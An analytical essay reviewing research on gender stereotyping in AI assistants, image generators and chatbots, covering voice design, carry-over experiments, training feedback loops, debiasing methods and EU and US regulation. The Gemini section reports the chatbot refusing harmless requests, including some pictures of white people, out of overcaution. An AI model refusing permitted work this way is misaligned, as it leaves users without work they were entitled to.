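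If that is right, female-voiced agents seem to attract more sexual talk and also get less approval when they respond to it. A company that chose its agents' replies by user ratings could therefore unintentionally make its female agents more submissive than its male ones.

Voice pitch may also matter. Benedict Jones and colleagues at the University of Strathclyde analysed the impressions of 700 people and found that even slightly lower voices sounded much more aggressive. UKRI suggests that designers could use pitch to reduce abuse, presumably because people are warier of insulting someone who sounds aggressive. At the time, the team had not tested whether pitch changes how users behave. Users may also not want a threatening voice in their home.

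### When a female voice helps

The same tendency to treat machines like people can benefit women. Hwang and Won (2024) added an AI teammate with a male or female voice to teams in which either women or men were outnumbered. Outnumbered women talked more and contributed more ideas when the AI sounded female.

This may be because the female voice made these women feel less alone in the group, even though they knew it belonged to a machine. Outnumbered men also talked more with an AI that sounded like them, but they focused less on the team's work.

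Here the female voice belonged to a colleague who took part in the discussion. An assistant that only took notes and booked the next meeting might not have encouraged anyone to speak, and the only other female voice in the room would have been doing a secretary's job.

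## Whether contact with stereotyped AI changes views of people

Critics suggest that people who give orders to a female-seeming assistant might come to expect obedience from women, and that people who keep seeing stereotyped stories, pictures or advice might come to believe the stereotypes.

Liu (2024), in *Exploring Gender Biases in Language Patterns of Human-Conversational Agent Conversations*, puts the first idea clearly: users who command a female agent and "internalize this role" may talk less respectfully to women in real life. A survey can't settle this, because some people may simply be rude to both. A convincing experiment would need four things:

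1. Random assignment, so that the people who get the stereotyped agent or output are otherwise like those who don't.
2. A measure before and after contact, to show how much people changed.
3. A human target, meaning that the final task is about people and not about the agent.
4. A delay of days or weeks before a final measure, to tell a lasting change from a passing impression.

The experiment also needs comparison groups that separate the effect of the agent's gender from the effect of its role. Liu's paper proposes such an experiment but reports no results from it. Participants would work with a female, male or neutral agent that acted as either a personal assistant or a technical expert, and then chat with a human woman. The combination of gender and role would be the cause if only the female personal assistant made people less respectful, whereas a similar effect from the male assistant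 would mean that giving orders is enough. The design does not include a delay before the chat.

### Choosing a human after Jennifer or Charles

*Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) reports the most direct test. Participants played a game with 35 cards. A green card, always visible, was worth 10 tokens. One hidden card was blue and worth 24 tokens, one was red and worth 40, and the rest were blank. Each token was worth 10 cents. In every round, participants could search for the red card themselves or delegate the search to an assistant.

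Players who searched chose their probability of success, E, and paid more for a higher one. If they succeeded, they could take the red card, and if they failed, they got the green one:

expected payoff = 40E + 10(1 − E) − 25E²

This is highest when E is 0.6, which gives 19 tokens. The assistant searched for free, but it took the blue card if it succeeded and the green one if it failed. With a success rate of e, delegating was worth:

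expected payoff = 24e + 10(1 − e)

A "high-quality" assistant succeeded 80 per cent of the time and was worth 21.2 tokens, so players should have delegated. A "low-quality" one succeeded 60 per cent of the time and was worth 18.4 tokens, so players should have done the search themselves. The assistant's name did not affect these payoffs.

In Study 1, 660 people were each given a virtual or human assistant named Jennifer, named Charles or unnamed. The "human" assistants were recorded choices of earlier participants. Everyone played ten rounds at each quality level. When virtual assistants were low-quality, people delegated less to Charles (57.7 per cent of rounds) than to Jennifer (62.4 per cent), but when human assistants were low-quality, they delegated more to Charles (61.7 per cent) than to Jennifer (53.9 per cent). For virtual assistants, delegation under either name did not differ significantly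 from delegation to an unnamed assistant once the analysis accounted for each person making ten decisions.

Participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair women or men with pleasant words. Those who had met the high-quality virtual Jennifer before the low-quality one were about 46 percentage points more likely to favour women on the test. Meeting Charles in the same order made people about 47 points less likely to favour women. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that first impressions of an assistant carry over to views of people.

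These effects are implausibly large. Every participant met both the better and the worse assistant, so only the order differed, and the better one was worth just 28 cents more per round. Meeting the better assistant first also favoured women by more than 40 points when the assistant had no name. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because most real virtual assistants are female. But the effect was just as large for nameless human assistants, and participants rated the nameless assistants as only slightly more female than male. A quirk of the test or the analysis seems at least as likely to be the cause.

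Study 2 was a better test of carry-over. Another 637 people played ten rounds with a virtual Jennifer, Charles or nameless assistant of one quality level. They then chose a human assistant for ten more rounds from Mary, Elizabeth, Thomas and Richard. The researchers told them that all four had the same 80 per cent success rate, so participants had only the names to go on. This table shows how many chose Mary or Elizabeth:

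| Virtual assistant they had used | All participants | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality Jennifer | 63.1% | 52.5% | 69.8% |
| Low-quality Charles | 69.6% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| Low-quality, nameless | 63.3% | 43.6% | 76.3% |
| High-quality Jennifer | 68.3% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| High-quality Charles | 65.0% | 54.8% | 70.7% |
| High-quality, nameless | 60.4% | 56.2% | 63.8% |

Among all participants, the virtual assistant's gender made no significant difference. The exception was that women who had used the low-quality Charles were more likely to choose a female human than women who had used the other low-quality assistants. The lowest p-value was 0.005, but the researchers made 12 such comparisons after splitting people by sex and assistant quality. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 6 per cent of the time.

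This effect, if real, put women off male assistants, which is not what critics fear. People chose a female human about as often after a low-quality assistant named Jennifer as after a low-quality nameless one. This is weak evidence against the charge by West and colleagues that assistants' mistakes reflect badly on women. But with only about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

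Using Jennifer also did not make people noticeably more likely to choose a woman as an assistant. Across both quality levels, 66 per cent chose a woman after using Jennifer, 67 per cent after Charles and 62 per cent after an assistant with no name. Some of the general preference for women may reflect a liking for the name Elizabeth, which 272 people chose, compared with 142 who chose Mary.

The study is decent evidence that an AI's female name does not have a strong, immediate effect on which human assistant people choose. It is much weaker evidence about Alexa, which has a voice, obeys spoken commands and may be in someone's home for years. The study also measured only whom people chose, and someone who chose Elizabeth could still be rude to her.

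### Advice about strangers

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, studied stereotyped outputs instead of a gendered agent. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of young White men and women and picked the character traits that best fitted their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored each trait from 1 (strongly linked to the female stereotype) to 5 (strongly linked to the male one). The researchers measured stereotyping as:

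bias = average score of traits chosen for men − average score of traits chosen for women

Participants judged 24 faces alone and then 24 new faces with suggestions they believed came from an AI that analysed faces. In fact, the researchers had prepared the suggestions beforehand. In the first two experiments, the suggestions were two highlighted traits out of the six on screen. In the other two, they were short descriptions that GPT-3.5 had written based on three of the nine traits on screen.

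Every group stereotyped the faces to some extent even without suggestions. Stereotyped suggestions increased this bias, and counter-stereotyped ones reversed it, so people chose more masculine traits for women than for men. Descriptions built on gender-neutral traits removed the bias in the third experiment but not in the fourth, where GPT-3.5 could paraphrase the traits and participants picked the neutral ones less often.

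Allan and colleagues also argue that stereotyped suggestions spread more effectively than counter-stereotyped ones. In the second experiment, participants ended up with 46 per cent of the bias in the stereotyped suggestions, but only 29 per cent of the bias in the counter-stereotyped ones. However, these figures measure participants' final bias, not how much it changed. Participants already leaned towards the stereotype, so the figure for stereotyped suggestions would have been higher even if both kinds had influenced them equally. How often participants followed the suggestions is better evidence. They accepted masculine traits for women as readily as feminine ones, but resisted feminine traits for men.

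None of this shows a lasting change of belief, because the advice stayed on screen while people chose. Participants knew nothing about the strangers except their faces, so if an AI that supposedly reads character described a woman as gentle, they could pick "gentle" for her without believing anything new about women in general. Some may also have followed the suggestions just to finish sooner.

The experiments ended with the faces that came with advice, so the researchers could not tell whether the bias outlasted the advice. They could have tested this by adding a third set of faces without advice, and another a week later. But biased advice can do harm even if it changes nobody's beliefs. Managers who read biased AI summaries of job applicants could treat the women unfairly without changing their own opinion of women.

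Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) tested belief more directly in two experiments that showed 2,065 American adults a chatbot's response containing an unsupported sexist stereotype. Politically conservative women judged the stereotype more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but liberal women and conservative men did not. A human-like design may therefore make a stereotype more convincing to some people, although someone who rates one sentence as accurate won't necessarily treat women differently.

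### Pictures of people at work

Most of the experiments on pictures come closer to showing that people's views changed, because participants answered the main questions after the pictures had gone. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Before and after seeing such pictures, participants repeatedly looked at six real faces (one man and one woman from each of the White, Asian and Black groups) and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager.

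Participants chose the White man 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the AI pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. Among participants who saw the AI pictures, the share of choices that went to men of any ethnicity rose by about 5 points, and so did the share that went to White people. Glickman and Sharot got the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task, which is reassuring because the original experiment had only 100 people, including the control group.

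The choices don't show what participants thought about the actual workforce. Someone who believes White men are the largest group of financial managers, but far from a majority, could reasonably pick the White man every time. A small change in belief can therefore produce a large change in choices. Participants also knew the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, so some may have guessed what the experiment was about.

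AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, asked for estimates instead. Each participant saw six AI-generated faces, described them and then answered a question about a whole group:

| What people estimated | Uniform pictures | Varied pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of chefs, dietitians or journalists who are White | Six White people | One person of each of six races |
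| Share of accountants, mathematicians or tailors who are men | Six men | Three men and three women |
| Share of Middle Eastern men with beards | Six men with beards | Men with varying facial hair |
| Share of Middle Eastern women with head coverings | Six women with head coverings | Three with and three without |

People who saw varied pictures gave lower estimates on all four questions than people who saw no pictures. Uniform pictures raised the estimates on every question except the first, perhaps because people already expected most American chefs, dietitians and journalists to be White. Telling participants that an artist had made the pictures, rather than an AI, made no significant difference.

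The questions about Middle Eastern people concern a real tendency of the generator. When AlDahoul and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL to generate images of people of six races, the Middle Eastern faces were the most alike and the White faces the most varied. The researchers count any lower estimate as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is more accurate only if people started too high. Participants had also just described the race, gender, beard or head covering of each face, which made that feature hard to ignore when they answered.

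Only one of these experiments included a delay. In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had 423 Americans use Google to find either pictures or news text about various occupations. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men.

People who had searched for pictures gave more strongly gendered ratings than people who had read text or the control group, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the average rating for "model" was 0.32 towards the female end among people who had read text and 0.62 among those who had looked at pictures. Reading text had no detectable effect compared with the control group, probably because gender is easier to leave out of text than out of a photograph.

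Participants also took an implicit association test, immediately and again three days later, that measured how strongly they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. After three days, only those who had searched for pictures still had a significantly stronger bias than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results suggestive because these scores were less stable across their studies than people's stated ratings. They measured the stated ratings only on the first day. The pictures came from a search engine, but AI pictures would probably have a similar immediate effect, since AlDahoul's participants reacted to pictures the same way regardless of who they thought had made them.

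*The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes a study from before image generators in which changing the mix of women and men in image search results altered people's estimates of who does a job.

None of the main experiments has all four features of a convincing test:

| Experiment | Random assignment | Measure before contact | Final task | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Study 2 | Yes | No | Choose a human assistant | None |
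| Allan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Describe strangers | None, and advice still visible |
| Glickman and Sharot | Separate control group | Yes | Pick the likeliest financial manager | None |
| AlDahoul and colleagues | Yes | No | Estimate shares of a group | None |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Yes | No | Rate the gender of occupations | Three days, implicit test only |

The lack of a measurement before contact matters least, because random assignment makes the groups similar at the start. The lack of a delay between contact and measurement is more serious. Glickman and Sharot say it is still unknown how long such effects last, but that even temporary ones could matter when so many people use AI. That seems right for a recruiter who looks at AI pictures of managers just before reading applications, but less so for someone who scrolls past them on the bus.

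### When outputs become training data

A stereotype could also grow from one model to the next. A model learns a skewed pattern from human writing and photographs, exaggerates it, and produces text and pictures that people see and post online. A later model then trains on this material and on what people have written under its influence. AI-generated material is plentiful; Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are circulating online.

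In Live Science, Vijeyarasa makes a similar but overstated claim about conversations, that every sexist command "feeds back into systems that shape future outputs". An ordinary chat doesn't alter the model, and it can influence a later one only if the company trains on it. Even then, the effect depends on how the company uses the chat, because developers can also use examples of abuse to teach a model to respond better.

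Glickman and Sharot reproduced most of the loop in the laboratory, using a task unrelated to gender or ethnicity. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it labelled sets "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

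The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were unreliable. If a program can learn nothing useful from the faces, but 53 per cent of the answers it trains on are "sad", it can match 53 per cent of them by always answering "sad", which is better than guessing. When the researchers trained the program on random answers with that split, it called every set sad. When they trained it on correct answers, with just enough of them switched to make 53 per cent "sad", its bias was only 3 points.

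Next, a new group of people judged sets of faces and saw the program's answer after giving their own. They answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before they had seen any of the program's answers, and 61.4 per cent of the time by the last part of the experiment. Because they gave their first answer to each set before seeing the program's, they had picked up its bias rather than copying its answers. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because people took them less seriously. When the other answer differed from theirs, people changed their own in 33 per cent of cases if it came from the program and 11 per cent if it came from a human.

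The experiment was one step short of a full loop because the researchers didn't train a new program on the second group's answers. The studies of financial managers and other occupations covered even less of the loop, showing that pictures can influence people's answers but not that those people then wrote or drew anything more stereotyped.

AlDahoul and colleagues give some evidence on whether real image generators exaggerate patterns in their training data. For the prompt "a photo of a person", 65 per cent of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures showed men, compared with about half in a sample of its training pictures. But the share of White people fell from 63 per cent in the sample to 47 per cent in the outputs. The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so neither comparison is exact, but together they suggest that generators don't always exaggerate.

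Developers can also interrupt or redirect the loop. If post-training helped cause the surplus of women in the stories Chen and colleagues collected, a future model trained on such stories could reproduce that surplus instead of a shortage.

### Which explanations fit the results

West and colleagues relied on repeated association as the mechanism when they criticized female assistants. That mechanism fits the picture experiments fairly well, and it also explains why Glickman and Sharot's participants became more biased the longer they used the program.

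The same theory gives a reason to expect small or short-lived effects outside the laboratory. If six uniform pictures can raise people's estimates and six varied ones can lower them, the next six pictures someone sees can undo the change. People also meet real accountants, watch films and read the news. To have much influence over several years, an AI system would need to supply a large share of what someone sees about a group, or be skewed in the same direction as everything else they see.

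Children might be more vulnerable because a child who has never met a financial manager has little to compare a picture of one with. Glickman and Sharot are particularly concerned about children because their ideas are more flexible. These experiments all tested adults, but researchers could test children by randomly giving families different sets of AI-written bedtime stories for a few months and then asking the children which jobs women and men can do.

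The best-known complaints about Siri and Alexa rest on the theory of role learning, which holds that people get used to commanding a female assistant and then do the same to real women. This theory has the least support. It predicts that people would treat women differently after using Jennifer than after using Charles, and Yang and colleagues found no such difference in whom people chose. But their participants only delegated a card search to a name on a screen, which gave them little practice at ordering a woman about. The theory therefore remains largely untested, and an experiment like Liu's, with a spoken assistant and several weeks of use, would test it much better.

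Confirmation is the idea that people more readily accept outputs that match their existing beliefs. *The Digital Mirror* reports that people rated image search results more highly when the results fitted occupational stereotypes, and Allan's participants were reluctant to accept feminine traits for men. If confirmation is the main mechanism, stereotyped AI would mostly strengthen the views of people who already hold them, and averaging across everyone would hide the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected something like this but found an effect only among conservative women. They attribute the result partly to conservatives' tendency towards sexist beliefs, but conservative men should then have shown the effect too, so the result doesn't fit the theory well.

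## Design changes and rules meant to reduce stereotyping

A company that wants its agent to reinforce fewer stereotypes has to decide whether the agent should have a gender at all. Fossa and Sucameli (2022), in *Gender Bias and Conversational Agents*, set out four positions on gender markers in agents with an animated face or body:

1. Developers may use any gender marker that makes the agent work better.
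2. Developers should not use gender markers, even useful ones.
3. Developers may use gender markers that don't spread a discriminatory view of women or men.
4. Developers should use gender markers to counter discriminatory views.

Suppose a company is designing an assistant that helps people change a flat tyre, and its customers think of mechanics as men. On the first position, the company may give the assistant a deep voice and shouldn't be blamed for reflecting a belief it didn't invent. Fossa and Sucameli reply that reflecting a bias also affects how people see the group it concerns, so a company that repeats the bias helps to make it normal.

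This reply depends on carry-over, and they admit that they know of no hard evidence for it. Anyone who finds carry-over implausible can keep the first position, unless they object to stereotyped depictions regardless of their effects.

They reject the second position partly because people infer a gender from the task alone, so developers could never remove every marker. They also expect users to reject an agent they can't categorize. That prediction now looks wrong, since ChatGPT became hugely popular as a text chatbot with no human name, voice or face.

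Fossa and Sucameli prefer the third position. It would allow a female agent at the reception of a women's sauna, but not Cyberella, a virtual presenter in a short skirt and high heels. They leave open whether companies' own ethics committees could be trusted to decide less obvious cases or whether a public agency would have to review each design.

Under the fourth position, a developer might give a male virtual secretary to a company run mostly by older men. They worry that this could be manipulative, because the developer would be trying to improve its customers' morals without being asked. They might accept it if the developer told users what it was doing and opposed only biases that are widely recognized as wrong.

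The practical argument for keeping gender markers is that familiar agents are easier to use. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) cites a study of 198 people in Singapore who felt more comfortable with a masculine-looking security robot and a feminine-looking cleaning robot. Their comfort probably comes from gender stereotypes about those jobs.

Representation is a better reason to use gender markers. Danielescu and colleagues developed a synthetic voice called Sam with help from non-binary and transgender people. Non-binary users were more likely than others to prefer a non-binary voice. A ban on gender markers would rule out Sam as well as Cyberella.

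### Voices between male and female

A gender-ambiguous voice is meant to keep listeners from attributing a gender to it, which is the second step from marker to harm. Men's voices average about 100 to 120 hertz in pitch and women's about 200 to 220, so designers aim for roughly 145 to 165. They also adjust the vowel resonances, which differ between men and women because men usually have longer vocal tracts.

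Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, tested a gender-ambiguous voice on German speakers. They randomly assigned 343 people to hear an assistant called Kim, a unisex name in German, talk about aeroplanes, love or penguins in a male, female or ambiguous voice. Participants then rated the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female).

The ambiguous voice received an average rating of 2.82, close to the midpoint of 3, but only 20 per cent of listeners chose the midpoint. 46 per cent leaned towards male and 34 per cent towards female. The midpoint also covered people who couldn't judge, so some of the 20 per cent may not have heard the voice as ambiguous.

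Listeners did attribute a gender to the voice less strongly. Only about a quarter placed it at either end of the scale, compared with about 90 per cent for the ordinary male and female voices. Its rating for stereotypically feminine traits, such as warmth, was also between the other two, at 2.28, compared with 2.05 for the male voice and 2.47 for the female one.

A possible drawback is that the ambiguous voice scored about a quarter of a point lower than the others on stereotypically masculine traits related to getting things done. Its difference from the female voice was only just statistically significant, and its difference from the male voice was not significant in the main analysis.

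The topic had no significant effect on the gender people heard. However, people who considered their topic feminine rated the ambiguous voice as much more female than did people who considered theirs masculine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt take this as a sign that listeners use context to judge a voice's gender when it is unclear. But participants gave both ratings after listening, so some may have judged the topic more feminine because they thought a woman was talking about it.

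Q, an earlier ambiguous voice that Copenhagen Pride created with several partners, did better. Half of about 4,500 raters heard it as ambiguous, and the rest were evenly split between hearing it as male and hearing it as female. Reina and colleagues describe the raters as non-binary, while Mooshammer and Etzrodt call them only participants. The difference matters because people who are used to androgyny may recognize it more readily.

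The same problem arises with ethnicity. Mooshammer and Etzrodt mention research in which about equal shares of listeners heard newer Siri voices as Black and as White. When a voice divides listeners this way, most of them don't hear it as neutral.

### Neutral faces

Reina and colleagues showed nine computer-generated faces (three masculine, three feminine and three neutral) to 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people, and told them that the faces were prototypes for a virtual assistant. This table shows the average ratings across all the faces:

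| Rating | Women | Men | Non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, such as leadership (1–7) | 4.41 | 4.52 | 3.26 |
| Communion, such as kindness (1–7) | 4.16 | 4.36 | 3.15 |
| Willingness to interact (1–7) | 4.20 | 4.52 | 2.77 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.35 | 3.38 | 2.73 |

Non-binary participants gave lower ratings on every scale, and they didn't significantly prefer the neutral faces. The gender of the face made no significant difference to anyone's ratings. This doesn't show that avatars' gender is unimportant, because the faces lacked the usual markers such as hairstyles, make-up and clothes, and nine faces are too few to detect a modest effect.

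It is not clear why non-binary people rated the faces lower. They scored much lower on questionnaires about prejudice towards women and men, and the gaps in agency, communion and likeability were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for those scores. But people who were more hostile towards men also gave higher ratings, even to masculine faces, which would make sense if some people tend to give high numbers on questionnaires. Non-binary participants may also have disliked the idea of a virtual assistant, whatever its face.

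Reina and colleagues conclude that designers should offer varied, customizable avatars instead of searching for a neutral one. That may be good advice, but they didn't test customizable avatars.

### Letting users or chance decide

Since 2021, Apple has let new English-speaking users of Siri pick a voice, so users choose the gender marker instead of the company. This reduces the share of female assistants only if enough users pick a voice that isn't female, and Apple doesn't seem to have published what they picked. Users can also choose according to their own stereotypes, as some participants did when they designed companions in a study by Wang and colleagues. The strongest argument for choice is that it lets people have an agent they identify with, though it adds a question to set-up.

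A company can also assign voices at random. In 2019 Google announced that new users of Google Assistant in several countries outside the United States would have an equal chance of getting a traditionally male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Google labelled the voices by colour instead of gender. Random assignment gives each voice to about the same number of users without asking them to choose. However, about half of them still give orders to a female-sounding voice, and the script may still have been written for a female character.

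Random assignment would also let companies test for carry-over in the long term, an advantage they seem to have neglected. A company could survey users a year later to see whether those assigned the female voice had different views of women, although it would have to account for people who had switched voices.

Giving agents a gender that goes against the stereotype is more ambitious because it aims directly at carry-over. In experiments by Allan and colleagues, suggestions that went against stereotypes reversed people's bias, at least while the suggestions were on screen. Reina and colleagues describe a study in which 400 people heard male or female robots discuss the shortage of women in science and technology, or men's low use of parental leave. Participants, especially men, found the female robots less credible when the robots challenged stereotypes about women.

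The penalty therefore seems to fall mainly on female agents. Videira and DeAndrea likewise found that an unsuitable task reduced the credibility of feminine-seeming assistants but not masculine-seeming ones. A company could lose some of its customers' trust by presenting an agent as a female mechanic, but may lose very little by presenting one as a male secretary.

### Making the agent less human

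A developer can remove several chosen markers at once by dropping the human name, face and backstory. Some indirect evidence suggests that this helps. Reina and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the gender of a small robot's voice did not significantly affect people's attitudes, perhaps because the robot didn't look human enough for people to apply gender expectations to it. Vijeyarasa also gave figures in which a robot without a gender attracted far less sexual talk than male or female agents.

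Removing identity markers can make an assistant seem less warm. Participants in the Limerick experiment trusted human-like assistants more, and users may find a gender-neutral chatbot impersonal. That probably matters little for software that books meetings but a lot for a companion app. Removing markers also doesn't guarantee neutrality, since people tend to perceive ChatGPT as male.

Emergent markers need a different approach, such as instructing an agent never to claim a gender or, in Polish, to write "here is the result" instead of the gendered "I found". There seem to be no published tests of how well assistants follow such instructions about their own verbs. The closest evidence, from machine translation and from the agents that Fadaei and colleagues told to be neutral, is fairly encouraging. But an agent that avoids the past tense will sometimes sound stilted, especially when it reports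 on work it has just finished.

### Balancing the characters in stories

The simplest remedy for stereotyping in generated stories is to ask for balance. Dimgba and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that asked for equal proportions of genders and ethnicities, using batches of 24 stories for each of 25 occupational groups.

They also tried a self-explanation method. They counted the characters in a model's first batch, showed it the result and asked it to explain the imbalance. They then repeated the request for balance and told the model to take its explanation into account. This table shows the share of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men:

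| Model | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Balance plus self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

The request for balance helped all three models, though GPT-4 Turbo only barely. Adding the explanation improved Claude's results but worsened the other two models' results. With GPT-4 Turbo, women then outnumbered men in 68 per cent of the groups, and men never outnumbered women.

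Self-explanation worked better when Dimgba and colleagues examined gender and ethnicity together, and all three models moved closer to equal shares. But the final prompt also asked for balanced genders *within each ethnicity*, which the simpler request had not mentioned. The more precise instruction, rather than the explanation, may therefore account for most of the improvement. A model's account of its own bias may also be wrong, as ChatGPT's was when it explained its Russian verb ending.

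Balancing works best when a model writes a batch of characters together, because it has access to the ones it has already written. When a user requests a single story about a nurse, the model has no access to the stories it wrote for other users. An application could solve this by choosing the nurse's gender at random before each request. The developer would still have to set the odds, which again raises the question of what to compare the outputs with. Balancing gender also wouldn't prevent stereotyped portrayals, such as male nurses who are embarrassed.

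### Tuning on inclusive language

Developers who can train a model can tune it to use inclusive language, which is a stronger option than giving it instructions. For *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, annotators rewrote Polish texts that used masculine nouns for everyone, adding feminine forms or choosing neutral wording. The researchers then tuned several models on about 23,500 examples and tested whether the models could make such changes in new texts.

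They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's changes that were right) and recall (the share of necessary changes that it made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

After tuning, the Polish model Bielik-11B had a precision of 72.7 per cent and a recall of 65.1 per cent, for an F1 of 68.7. Before tuning, its F1 was 0.5, and detailed written guidelines raised it only to about 3. The untuned scores were low partly because the model changed many words it should have left alone. The tuned model performed worse when given the guidelines.

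Tuning reduced Bielik-11B's general ability only slightly, with its score on a Polish knowledge test falling from 56.6 to 55.7 per cent. But on a human-written test, the tuned model's translations from English into Polish matched the inclusive reference texts less closely than the original model's did. The training examples also left out non-binary forms, which Polish has not yet standardized.

This tuning changes how a model writes about people but doesn't affect how it refers to itself. The same method could presumably teach an assistant to avoid gendered verbs if someone wrote suitable examples.

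### The Gemini pictures of February 2024

The best-known failure of balancing began at the start of February 2024, when Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot. Earlier generators had mostly shown light-skinned men, so Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people. This made sense when the user hadn't said who should appear, as in a request for football players or someone walking a dog.

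Later that month, users began posting Gemini's pictures of historical people. Requests for a 1943 German soldier produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and Gemini drew non-white popes, Vikings and American founding fathers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in a blog post the next day. The tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google did not explain exactly how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, suggested that the system might be adding ethnic terms to prompts without showing users.

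If so, a rule that adds variety whenever the user hasn't specified an ethnicity would explain the mistake. It would apply to "a German soldier in 1943" because the phrase doesn't mention ethnicity, even though the date and the army imply one. A better rule would first check whether the context already determines who should appear, and add variety only if it doesn't. This check requires some historical information, which Gemini's language model could certainly have supplied.

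Google let users generate pictures of people again in August 2024, starting with paying subscribers. The same balancing instruction would have been unremarkable in a request for "a doctor", so the episode doesn't show that balancing can't work. Software classified almost all the faces in Balestrio's test of Google's later pictures as white, so those pictures haven't been neutral either.

### Whether the rules reach a default female voice

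The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021, comes closest to a rule on female defaults. Under its chapter on gender, governments should keep gender stereotypes out of AI systems and find and correct any that get in. A government could reasonably apply this to a female default. But the Recommendation isn't binding, is addressed to governments rather than companies, and carries no penalties.

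The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it mostly regulates systems according to their use. It bans a few practices and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment. An ordinary assistant is in neither group. It must tell people they are dealing with an AI, but it can do so in any voice. The Act mentions gender equality only in two introductory recitals and in an article on voluntary codes of conduct.

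The EU amended the Act on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research page last updated in October 2026. The amendment also added two bans unrelated to an assistant's voice. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes them as covering "nudifier" apps and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material.

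Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help people who audit AI systems. It probably matters more for ethnicity than for gender, because EU data protection law specially protects data about ethnic origin but not data about gender.

Some lawyers think older European law already covers female AI assistants. Talking Humanities' *Gendered AI and the role of data protection law* (2018) presents the argument that a female default is indirect discrimination under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, because daily use will affect how people see women and so disadvantage them. The legal case therefore depends on whether using these assistants changes how people see women, and a court would presumably want evidence that it does.

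The American order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, applies only to language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites the Gemini pictures as an example of what went wrong. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into contracts and to obtain documentation from suppliers.

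The order concerns what a model's answers contain, so it doesn't cover a default female voice. It could affect output balancing, because the practices it opposes include manipulating the representation of race or sex in outputs. It makes an exception for judgments that the user asked for or can readily see, so a supplier that discloses its balancing instruction seems less likely to violate the order than one that hides it.

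### Should gendered harm count as high-risk?

In an article published by the University of Technology Sydney, Ramona Vijeyarasa argues that stereotyping and the normalization of abuse do not meet the threshold for an EU ban, and that most assistants also fall outside the EU's high-risk category. Vijeyarasa, who had already compared emerging AI laws in *Gendered Harms and the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), wants legislators to close this gap. Canada requires gender-based impact assessments, but only for government systems. Australia has indicated that it will rely on its existing laws.

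Vijeyarasa proposes that the law should recognize gendered harm as high-risk, require companies to assess their products' effects on gender and show that they have minimized any harm, and penalize those that fail. Vijeyarasa argues that better design and ethics guidelines achieve little without enforcement, and that voluntary codes can't change entrenched norms. Vijeyarasa doesn't want to ban female agents, and notes that chatbots in Kenya have improved young people's access to information about sexual and reproductive health.

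The main objection to imposing high-risk duties on assistants is the lack of evidence that assistants change how people treat women. These duties are expensive, and legislators usually reserve them for uses where a mistake can deprive someone of a job or a loan. The objection is weaker for people who think a demeaning depiction is harmful in itself, but they would still have to explain why an assistant's voice needs stricter rules than an advertisement or a film.

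The proposal also fits poorly with the EU's system, which treats hiring software as high-risk because of what it does. A company can usually tell whether it sells such software. But "gendered harm" describes an effect, so a company might not know whether its product was covered until it had done the assessment. Regulators would also face the question of who decides which markers are discriminatory, which Fossa and Sucameli left open.

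In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and already demands too much of high-risk systems, and considers the 2026 amendment largely cosmetic. Raposo isn't responding to Vijeyarasa, but anyone who shares this view is unlikely to want every talking assistant added to the high-risk list.

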